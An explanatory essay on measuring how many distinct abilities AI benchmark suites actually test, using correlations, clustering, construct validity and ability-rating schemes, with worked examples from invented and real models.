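# Counting distinct skills in AI evaluation suites

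## What a claim of breadth counts

Companies that build large language models publish a table of test scores with most major releases, covering mathematics, science, programming, image interpretation and other subjects. They use a long table to support a general claim, usually that the model is broadly capable and sometimes that it is broadly safe. How well the table supports that claim depends on how many different things the tests measure, and that number can be much smaller than the number of rows.

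Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is typical. It lists twenty tests, each with its own label (such as "Academic reasoning", "Screen understanding" and "Agentic tool use"), and gives scores for four models. Gemini 3 Pro came first on nineteen. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, where it scored 76.2%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (76.3%). In the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) concluded from such scores that the model could solve hard problems "across a vast array of topics". They also claimed breadth in safety testing, writing that the model had undergone "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model".

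The research group Epoch AI ranked the model first of 147 at release, but its *Gemini 3 Pro* page later ranked it 59th of 248. Headlines still sum up many tests in one claim. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked a newer Google model first on an index of nine evaluations, although the model led on only four of them.

How many separate things the nineteen wins showed depends on what "separate" means, and people who argue about the count often use the word differently. By Google's labels, there were nineteen. But models tend to improve on many tests at once, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a large set of scores in which a single dimension dominates.

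### The parts of a score table

An *item* is one question, prompt or scenario that a tester scores. A *benchmark* is a named set of items reported with one or more scores. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model gets a point when its final answer matches the stored one exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the task and the metric, here the word problems and the exact-match scoring, from the phenomenon that the benchmark's makers want to measure, which for GSM8K is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Anyone can inspect the word problems, but the reasoning has to be inferred.

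A *suite* is a collection of benchmarks or task categories reported together to support a general claim. Google's twenty rows are a suite. An evaluator may group the items in a suite into *task types*, each counted as one kind of task.

A *score matrix* has a row for each model and a column for each test. Google's has four models and twenty benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, built one from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. A column can also represent a single test item, with a 1 for each model that got it right and a 0 for each that did not.

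The models in the rows are the *model population*, and any claim that two tests "go together" is a claim about those models. A *latent factor* is an unobserved quantity that an analyst infers from scores that rise and fall together across the population. "Mathematical ability" is a candidate because it can't be observed directly but would explain why a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark usually does well on another.

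### Four models, three tests

Take four invented models and three tests: programming in Python, programming in Java, and translation between human languages.

| Model | Python | Java | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 40 |

Each model's Java score is its Python score plus five, so the Java column could be filled in without running the test. Java has its own syntax and libraries, but the Java test adds no information about how these four models rank.

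The usual measure of this is the *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. For two columns x and y it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. The Python scores lie −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from their average of 50. The Java scores lie at exactly the same distances from their average of 55, so r = 2000/2000 = 1. For translation the distances are 15, −25, 25 and −15. Multiplied by the Python distances and summed, they give −400, and r = −400/√(2000 × 1700), or about −0.22. The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. It is again 1 for Python and Java, and exactly 0 for Python and translation. With only four models, the difference between −0.22 and 0 means nothing.

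With twenty columns there are 190 pairs, too many to take in one by one. *Principal component analysis* condenses them. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The variance that each component captures is its *eigenvalue*. If the analyst first puts all columns on a common scale, the eigenvalues add up to the number of columns. In the example they are about 2.09, 0.91 and 0. The first component accounts for 70% of the variation, the second for 30% and the third for none, so the models differ in only two directions across the three tests.

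Model E, whose developer trained it on Java and no other programming language, scores 20 on Python, 85 on Java and 55 on translation. Adding it to the first four models lowers the correlation between Python and Java from 1.0 to 0.47 and raises the third component's share of the variation from zero to 18%. The items and the first four models' scores haven't changed, so the earlier overlap came from those models, which all happened to have learned the two languages together.

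### Three meanings of "distinct"

Tests can differ in *content*, meaning what they cover. Tests of Python and Java differ in this way, and so do all twenty rows of Google's table, at least judging by their labels.

Two tests can differ in *ranking*, which means they put models in a different order or at different relative distances. For models A to D, Python and translation differ in this way, but Python and Java do not. Google's table has real cases of both. Its rows for academic reasoning, scientific knowledge, mathematics, competitive coding, multilingual questions and long documents all give the same order: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two rows with "coding" in their labels rank the models very differently, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 last on LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of competition problems, and first on SWE-bench Verified. This evidence is suggestive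 at best. Gemini 3 Pro is first in almost every row, which leaves only six possible orders for the other three models, so some rows are bound to match by chance.

Tests can also differ in *cause*, meaning that a developer can raise the score on one without raising the score on the other. Model E shows that this is possible for Python and Java in the invented world. The first four models could not have shown this, however many Python and Java items they answered.

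Scores that always move together need not come from a single skill. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for each one separately and every score still rises. Telling these worlds apart takes other evidence, such as a model deliberately trained in a lopsided way.

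Some real models resemble E, though less neatly. In *Can Programming Languages Boost Each Other via Instruction Tuning?*, Zan, Yu and colleagues (2023) took StarCoder 7B, an open model for writing code, and trained separate copies of it, each on about 9,000 exercises in one language. The Java copy rose from 23.2% to 37.8% on a Java test and from 26.8% to 35.4% on the Python version, so over half of the gain carried over to Python. Java and Python may be one skill, but the copy trained on HTML, a language for laying out web pages, gained slightly more on the Java test than the Java copy did. Zan and colleagues suspect that the exercises mostly brought out abilities the model already had, such as following instructions. If so, the shared cause of the gains is something other than knowledge of programming languages.

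Causes can also run in only one direction, which a correlation can't show because Python's correlation with Java equals Java's with Python. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a fixed amount of code. One version saw the target language's data twice, and another saw it once, together with an equal amount of a second language. Six of the seven languages did better with any partner than with repetition. Python helped the other six, but did slightly worse with five of them as partners than with repetition.

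### Evidence that a test measures what its name promises

Nobody can measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly, as one measures height. Psychologists call such an attribute a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about it. The idea goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity comes up whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that has no direct measurement. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their definition to AI.

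The standard way of checking comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They ask for *convergent* evidence that different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and *discriminant* evidence that measures of different things do not agree too closely. People tend to forget the discriminant half, but Campbell and Fiske warned, "Tests can be invalidated by too high correlations with other tests".

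In 1936, R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. The social subtest on sense of humour correlated at only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other social subtests, on remembering names and faces and on recognising mental states, but at 0.48 with the comprehension part of the mental alertness test. The social subtests had more in common with ordinary intelligence questions than with each other, so these correlations gave little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate dimension.

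*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the same reasoning to two AI mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH is no more closely correlated with FrontierMath than with a geography quiz, the scores give no evidence that the benchmarks measure mathematical skill rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

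High correlations can also come from how the skills are measured. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and the method itself affects the scores. In an early set of teacher ratings, intelligence and quality of voice correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave higher ratings on everything. Correlation that comes from a shared format or judge rather than a shared skill is *method variance*. To separate it from the effect of a shared skill, a tester has to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations across all the combinations.

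AI benchmarks rarely come in such a grid. Desai and colleagues add that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a new one has no trusted benchmark to be compared with. They instead compare groups of benchmarks, testing whether those with the same label correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks under other labels. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" often do not. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena.

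### Which claims need which meaning

The stronger a tester's claim, the more evidence it needs. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from this premise, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sorts the evidence by whether it concerns coverage of the subject, relations to other measures, or future performance.

A claim that one model is better than another in many respects should rest on tests that rank models differently. If Python and Java tests rank models A to D in the same order, a win on both should count as one win. Reporting both results is fine as long as nobody counts them as independent.

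Predicting scores on tests that nobody has run, by contrast, depends on overlap. A tester who knows only models A to D could save money by dropping the Java test and estimating each Java score as the Python score plus five. This rule is exact for those four models, but for model E it gives 25 when the true score is 85. The rule would be safe only if training could not produce one skill without the other. A prediction about new kinds of models therefore depends on what causes the skills to develop together, and past rankings are indirect evidence of that.

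A claim of breadth that is meant to rule out failures has to count what the tests cover, because correlation ignores the level of the scores. Suppose models A to D scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a test in a rare programming language. Those scores correlate with the Python scores at exactly 1.0, so the test would be redundant if we counted only distinct rankings. Yet model D, the best of the four, gets 92% of it wrong. Similarly, a safety suite might rank models identically on refusing requests for weapons instructions and on refusing requests for fraud. A model could still refuse nearly all the weapons requests and fail to refuse most of the fraud requests, so anyone deciding whether to release it needs to have run both tests.

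## Sorting tasks by content: labels, text similarity and lists of abilities

An evaluator who wants to know what a suite leaves out has to sort its tasks by what they require. This doesn't require scores, so it can be done before any model is tested. The easiest method is to use the designers' labels. An evaluator can also compare the wording of the items, rate each item against a fixed list of abilities, or start from the jobs people do.

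### Designers' labels

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, released a trial version of a safety benchmark in 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) listed 13 categories of hazard and supplied tests for seven. Because they published the whole list, readers can see that the other six had no tests. They also warned against using this version to judge the safety of any system. It covered only one use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant.

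The designers made the benchmark's 43,090 items from templates, combining sentence fragments with different ways of asking, so the number of items is a poor measure of the benchmark's breadth. For example, combining 200 fragments that each name a harmful act with 20 ways of asking about an act would produce 4,000 items that cover only 200 acts.

The number of categories also depends on the designer. AILuminate, a later MLCommons benchmark, has twelve hazard categories, and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, has fourteen, because their designers divided the subject differently. For capabilities, the OpenCompass platform has more than 60 subtasks under more than 25 "capability dimensions". A designer can always raise such a number by splitting a category, and no test result could prove the split wrong.

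### Similar wording

A computer can also sort prompts without labels. An *embedding* model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel.

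They removed prompts of extreme length and embedded the rest as vectors. They then used UMAP to reduce each vector to two numbers, which placed the prompts on a flat map and kept similar ones close together where possible. Finally, they used *k-means clustering* to divide the points into a chosen number of groups. This method places a centre for each group, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

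To check how well the groups separate, Bennion and colleagues used the *silhouette score*. For a single prompt it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 2, s is 0.5. A prompt on the border between two clusters scores 0, and one that is closer to another cluster than to its own gets a negative score. The score for the whole map is the average over all prompts.

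The best settings gave 0.470, and a second run gave 0.472, with six clusters. GPT-4 named the clusters from sample prompts, using the AEGIS 2.0 list of harms. The names included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

Bennion and colleagues call this a clear separation, which seems generous. A prompt that scores 0.47 is about 1.9 times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own, so the clusters could still overlap considerably. They also tried several embedding models, distance measures and settings and kept a combination with one of the highest scores, which inflates the result. The silhouette score peaked at six clusters, but the *elbow method*, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop making the groups much tighter, indicated five. They chose six partly because the AEGIS categories, which are a designer's list, had led them to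 expect more clusters.

The map was more useful for finding gaps. Gretel's dataset concentrated on privacy and had little about suicide, while WildGuardMix had a lot about self-harm. A developer who used only Gretel's prompts would learn little about how a model treats a suicidal user. But this method can find a gap in one dataset only if another dataset covers the missing topic. If none of the five had a prompt about poisoning a water supply, the map would not show that the topic was missing.

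Prompt length may explain part of the pattern. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in AEGIS, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in the other two datasets, which were also the two that stood out for their subjects. Some of the distance between clusters could therefore come from style.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, use embeddings to measure repetition within a benchmark. The text redundancy of two items is the inner product of their vectors, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. If all vectors have length 1, this is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An item's redundancy is its average with all the others:

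R(i) = Σ_{j≠i} ⟨Emb(x_i), Emb(x_j)⟩ / (N − 1),

where N is the number of items. The redundancy of the benchmark is the average of R(i) over all items.

If three items have pairwise inner products of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their redundancies are (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50 and (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the benchmark's redundancy is the average of these, 0.40. Three items with inner products of 0.4 for every pair would also give 0.40. The average therefore can't show whether a benchmark contains near-duplicates, and Wang and colleagues compare items pair by pair when they remove them. They work through the benchmark in order and drop any item that is too similar to an earlier one, either in its text or in which models get it right. Their formula compares each item with all earlier ones, including those already dropped. If B resembles A, and C resembles B but not A, they drop both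 B and C, even though C doesn't resemble A, the only one of the three that remains.

Similar wording is good evidence that two tasks are duplicates, but wording is poor evidence of whether they require the same skill. A word problem about apples and one about train tickets can require the same calculation. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 2^61 − 1 prime?" are almost the same sentence, but the second question is far harder.

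### Rating items by the abilities they need

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is meant to describe what an item requires and how much of it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

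The 18 scales run from 0 to 5+. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie each level to a number of people. At level 3, a group of 1,000 (10³) people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right. Each further level multiplies the group by ten. A well-known psychology test, which asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away, may be at level 4 for modelling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

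GPT-4o gave 289,944 ratings to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

Zhou and colleagues also define distinctness in a way that doesn't depend on any model. They call two scales conceptually redundant only if nobody could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. By this standard Python and Java are distinct, however closely models' scores on them agree, because it is easy to write a Java question that requires no Python. Only two pairs of scales had ratings correlated above 0.8 across the items. Both pairs included "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", which suggests this scale is the least separate of the 18.

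**From ratings to a model's abilities.** To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, got 62% of the selected items right and had an ability of 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a percentage score, this measure is largely unaffected by the mix of easy and hard items.

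This method still involves some such choices. Selecting items by their highest demand makes the result depend on which demands occur together in the collection, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also add an imaginary point to the curve at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it as much weight as all the real data together. Some models have ability values above 5, where there are no items, so those values depend heavily on this assumption.

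**From abilities to predictions.** Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because it falls short on the second scale. One simple formula turns each difference between ability a and demand d into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

which here gives 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which is too optimistic, because a surplus of one ability rarely makes up for the lack of another. Zhou and colleagues got better results from a generalised mean that gives low values more influence. It raises each p to the power 0.25, averages the results and raises the average to the power 4. In this example it gives 0.57, if we leave out guessing.

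For their main predictor, they trained a program for each of 15 models to predict success on an item directly from the item's 19 numbers, without using the ability profile. They measured the predictions by *AUROC*, the probability that an item the model gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than an item it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares this predictor with two that use the text of the question.

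| Information used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three do about equally well on familiar tasks, but the word embeddings are no better than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because they had captured the vocabulary of particular benchmarks. These embeddings are cruder than those Bennion and colleagues used, which puts text similarity at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Still, ratings of what an item requires generalized to new material better than embeddings of its wording did.

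Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed. That figure closely matches the AUROCs for those two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but AUROC and accuracy are different measures. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so always guessing success would have been 71% accurate for that model, with an AUROC of 0.5.

Prediction apparently does not need all 18 scales. With only six of the 19 numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar tasks and hardly changed on new benchmarks. Using only unusualness, length and guessability, which carry no information about subject or skill, still gave 0.74 on familiar tasks. The most useful scales also differed between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful number for predicting Llama models, but was not in the top ten for a family of small reasoning models from DeepSeek.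 The success of the predictions therefore supports the method of rating items more than any particular count of abilities.

The ratings can also be used to check designers' labels. In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team compares what the makers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with what the items required. Its validity percentage is the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. The highest was 40%, for SciBench, a set of science problems. Nine of the 14 got 0%, including collections of questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests. A score of 0% doesn't make a test worthless, because the standard is strict. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it includes a good range of levels on it. There were still real mismatches, such as a set of civil service exam questions that was supposedly about logical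 reasoning but also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Microsoft adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another.

Ratings can reveal repetition, as can wording and scores. Zhou and colleagues looked for items whose ten nearest neighbours had almost the same demands and deleted 90% of them at random. This cut the collection from 16,108 items to 6,179, and the 15 ability profiles barely changed.

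### Ten domains from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure versatility, they took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by finding which mental tests' scores tend to be correlated in people. They chose ten domains, adapted human tests to each, and gave each domain 10% of the total score.

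| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

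An advantage of equal weights is that knowledge stays at 10% of the score however many questions test it, whereas a developer who adds five more knowledge benchmarks to an ordinary suite makes knowledge count for more. Testing the abilities on the list also showed that neither model could learn something new and keep it, which knowledge and mathematics tests alone would not have revealed.

But the total depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* traces the domains back to a list of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The human list, which this 2026 paper reproduces, has one entry for long-term storage and retrieval, while Hendrycks and colleagues have two domains. If we average these two into one domain and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score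 rises from 57% to 61%. If we instead merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain of school learning, the score falls to 47%. The 2026 paper also groups eight of the ten domains into two dimensions and leaves out vision and hearing.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection in general form. The human theory is well tested, and its authors had no stake in any verdict about AI. But the evidence for the theory doesn't settle how to adapt the tests, weight the domains, treat memory or combine the results, so somebody still had to decide.

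The domains may also be a poor fit for machines. Before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, Zhou and colleagues had called working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems, yet those two domains make up a fifth of that paper's score. Psychologists also separated the domains by studying how people differ. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that hardly any healthy adult has, so there is little reason to expect models' abilities to separate into the same domains.

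The ADeLe Team mentions other recent lists, including one from Google DeepMind in March 2026 and one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in June 2025. Experts assign models their levels on the OECD's scales directly, without calculating them from test results. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of list is "not that relevant" if someone then checks how well the list predicts performance, but its own results cast some doubt on this. With the same simple formula, two older lists reached AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.67, compared with 0.76 for ADeLe's scales.

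### Tasks from real jobs

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, groups its tasks by occupation. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, favouring those with large total wages and mostly digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks that resemble their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

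Occupations exist independently of any benchmark, and governments list them and count the people in them. An evaluator who samples tasks by occupation can therefore work out how much paid work a suite leaves out. The same can't be done for cognitive abilities, because nobody can list them all. GDPval leaves out manual work, unpaid work and the smaller sectors by design.

Different occupations can require the same skills, however. A lawyer, an accountant and a nursing manager may all read long documents and write clear summaries for someone else. Forty-four occupations could therefore draw on far fewer than 44 skills, and a model that writes good summaries would do better in many of them. A single occupation can also include very different tasks, such as calming an angry client and checking a spreadsheet.

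Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two questions, saying they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". An evaluator can also combine them. Tolan and colleagues, whose rubric Zhou and colleagues built on, took tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks and marked which abilities each task needed. Marking GDPval's tasks in the same way would show which abilities recur across its 44 occupations.

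### A legal definition that nobody counts

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties that makers of narrower models don't have. Article 3(63), as Zhou and colleagues quote it, defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition gives no number of tasks and no rule for telling two tasks apart.

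The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoided counting distinct skills by using criteria that a regulator can check without running benchmarks. Their indicative criteria for a general-purpose model were that its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and that it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

The guidelines allow exceptions that depend on the content of a model's tasks. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose even if its training passed the threshold, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. But the guidelines rely on a shared sense of what counts as one kind of task. A developer could present transcription in fifty languages as fifty tasks, with a benchmark for each, and the guidelines give no method of counting that would refute this.

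### Where human categories and models part ways

Content categories describe tasks as people see them, and models may not differ along those lines. In the ADeLe profiles, Zhou and colleagues found that a model's size largely determined its abilities on the knowledge scales, whether the subject was chemistry or history. Training models to reason step by step before answering raised both their logical and quantitative reasoning and their ability to model other minds, though few people would put a logic puzzle and a question about someone's hurt feelings in the same category. The evidence on modeling other minds is thin, at around 300 items, but other categories also merge when evaluators compare which models pass them.

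The ADeLe Team argues against deriving the categories from AI models' scores, which is usually done by *factor analysis*, a family of methods for finding latent factors. It says factor analysis works on people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a varied set of tests. AI has neither advantage. New models replace old ones every few months, and studies of different sets of models and benchmarks have variously found one, two or three factors.

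The paper's deeper point is that factor analysis will not detect an ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has, because that ability explains none of the differences between them. Learning and retaining new information is an example. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so a score matrix containing only those two models would show no variation in it, although it may be the most important ability they lacked.

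Models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, meaning strong in some places and weak in others, so the ADeLe Team goes too far in calling these two beliefs inconsistent. The small number of factors describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness is how much one model's results differ between tasks. Both descriptions would be true if all models were excellent at algebra and hopeless at reading clocks, and differed only in overall strength.

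Finding omissions requires looking at content, because a test that nobody wrote has no column in the score matrix. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 benchmarks and found that most had level 0 on modelling minds and on spatial reasoning. Analysing the scores could not have revealed this unless someone had first decided that those abilities belonged on the list. ADeLe's own list has the same limit. Its first version covers only text, so it has no scale for hearing. It also has none for honesty or for willingness to help with a crime, so an evaluator could rate a suite on all 18 scales without noticing that it contained no safety tests.

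## Sorting tasks by which models pass them

Scores show which existing tests rank models in the same way, but they can't show which tests are missing. The usual method is to correlate every pair of tests and group the ones that agree most. The analyst doesn't have to decide what each test measures, but still has to make choices that change the number of groups.

### From a score matrix to groups

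The score matrix below shows how five invented models rank on four tests: Python, Java, algebra, and a brevity test that rewards short answers. A rank of 1 is best.

| Model | Python | Java | Algebra | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The analyst first correlates every pair of columns. For ranks without ties, the Spearman correlation has a shortcut,

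ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Python and Java disagree only about the order of W and X, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Algebra correlates at 0.7 with Python and 0.6 with Java. Brevity correlates at −0.8 with Python, −0.6 with Java and −0.2 with algebra.

The next step turns each correlation r into a distance, so that strongly correlated tests are close together. A common choice is 1 − |r|, where the bars remove any minus sign. Python is then 0.1 from Java, 0.2 from brevity and 0.3 from algebra.

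*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every test in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one remains. With *average linkage*, the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs of tests with one from each group. Python and Java merge first, at a distance of 0.1. Their group is 0.30 from brevity (the average of 0.2 and 0.4) and 0.35 from algebra, so brevity joins next. Algebra joins last, at 0.50.

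To get a number of groups, the analyst has to choose a *cut*, a distance above which merges don't count. A cut at 0.2 leaves three groups, 0.4 leaves two, and 0.6 leaves one.

The cut at 0.4 groups brevity with Python and Java, although the models that do best on the programming tests are some of the worst at being brief. This happens because the distance 1 − |r| is small for strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones. If the distance is 1 − r instead, Python and brevity are 1.8 apart. A cut at 0.4 still gives two groups, but algebra is now with the programming tests and brevity is on its own.

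Using 1 − |r| can be justified if the aim is prediction, since a good rank in Python predicts a bad rank in brevity. It is a poor choice for a claim of breadth, because it hides that no model does well on both tests.

The same problem occurs with real benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Among 188 of its models, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlated at −0.635. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5. The distance 1 − |r| is 0.365 for the 188 models and 0.5 for the full set, so the two tests count as more alike among the 188, where models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. Sha and Zhao advise keeping both tests when a correlation is strongly negative.

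*EuraGovExam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of civil service exam questions, instead measures the distance between two tasks by comparing their correlations with all the other tasks. By this measure Python and brevity would be far apart, because Python correlates positively with Java and algebra, while brevity correlates negatively with both.

The choice of cut also changes the number of groups in practice. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, clustered 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning by their scores for 51 models, using 1 − ρ as the distance. Only two pairs correlated above 0.8, at 0.876 and 0.860, so a cut at 0.10 leaves 12 groups, one at 0.13 leaves 11, and one at 0.20 leaves 10.

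Some developers choose the cut by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes clustering evaluation tasks by how they ranked 70 other models. The developers picked a cut that gave a convenient number of groups, then moved a few tasks so that each group had a single format. The six resulting groups were meant to help them decide which training data to change. This is a sensible use, but the number of groups doesn't measure how many skills there are, because the developers chose it for convenience.

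### Twenty kinds of function call and fourteen subjects

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can call pieces of software correctly, and divides its items into 20 categories. Sha and Zhao correlated the categories across 109 models and clustered them with average linkage and 1 − |r|. They got seven groups:

- calls that involve several functions (six categories)
- conversations with several turns (five)
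- simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript (three)
- web search (two)
- sensitivity to format (one)
- irrelevance detection (one)
- "live irrelevance" (one)

These sizes add up to 19, so the list leaves out one of the 20 categories.

The simple calls are a real counterpart to the invented Python and Java tests. Their scores correlate at up to 0.84, so reporting good results in all three languages adds little to reporting a good result in one. A correlation of 0.84 is a distance of 0.16, so a cut at 0.15 would separate the three languages and give at least nine groups. The count of seven therefore depends on the cut as well as the benchmark.

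Live irrelevance correlates negatively with most other categories. The irrelevance items test whether a model makes no call when none of the available functions fits the request. Models that call functions readily presumably do well on most other categories and badly on this one. Someone looking only at the average of all 20 categories could miss this difference.

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 14 subjects, from biology to economics. Sha and Zhao found a mean Spearman correlation of 0.95 between subjects, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics, so the 14 subject scores amount to roughly one score for comparing current models. Sha and Zhao identify the shared ability as general knowledge retrieval, but the correlations would be just as high if it were reasoning or skill at multiple-choice questions.

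### Average overlap with the other tests

Some analysts skip the clustering and give each test a single number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define a benchmark's redundancy as its mean rank correlation with the other benchmarks in its domain:

ρ(Y_i) = Σ_{j≠i} CORR(K_i, K_j) / (l − 1),

where l is the number of benchmarks and K_i is the ranking of models on benchmark i. They use the same formula for the categories within a benchmark.

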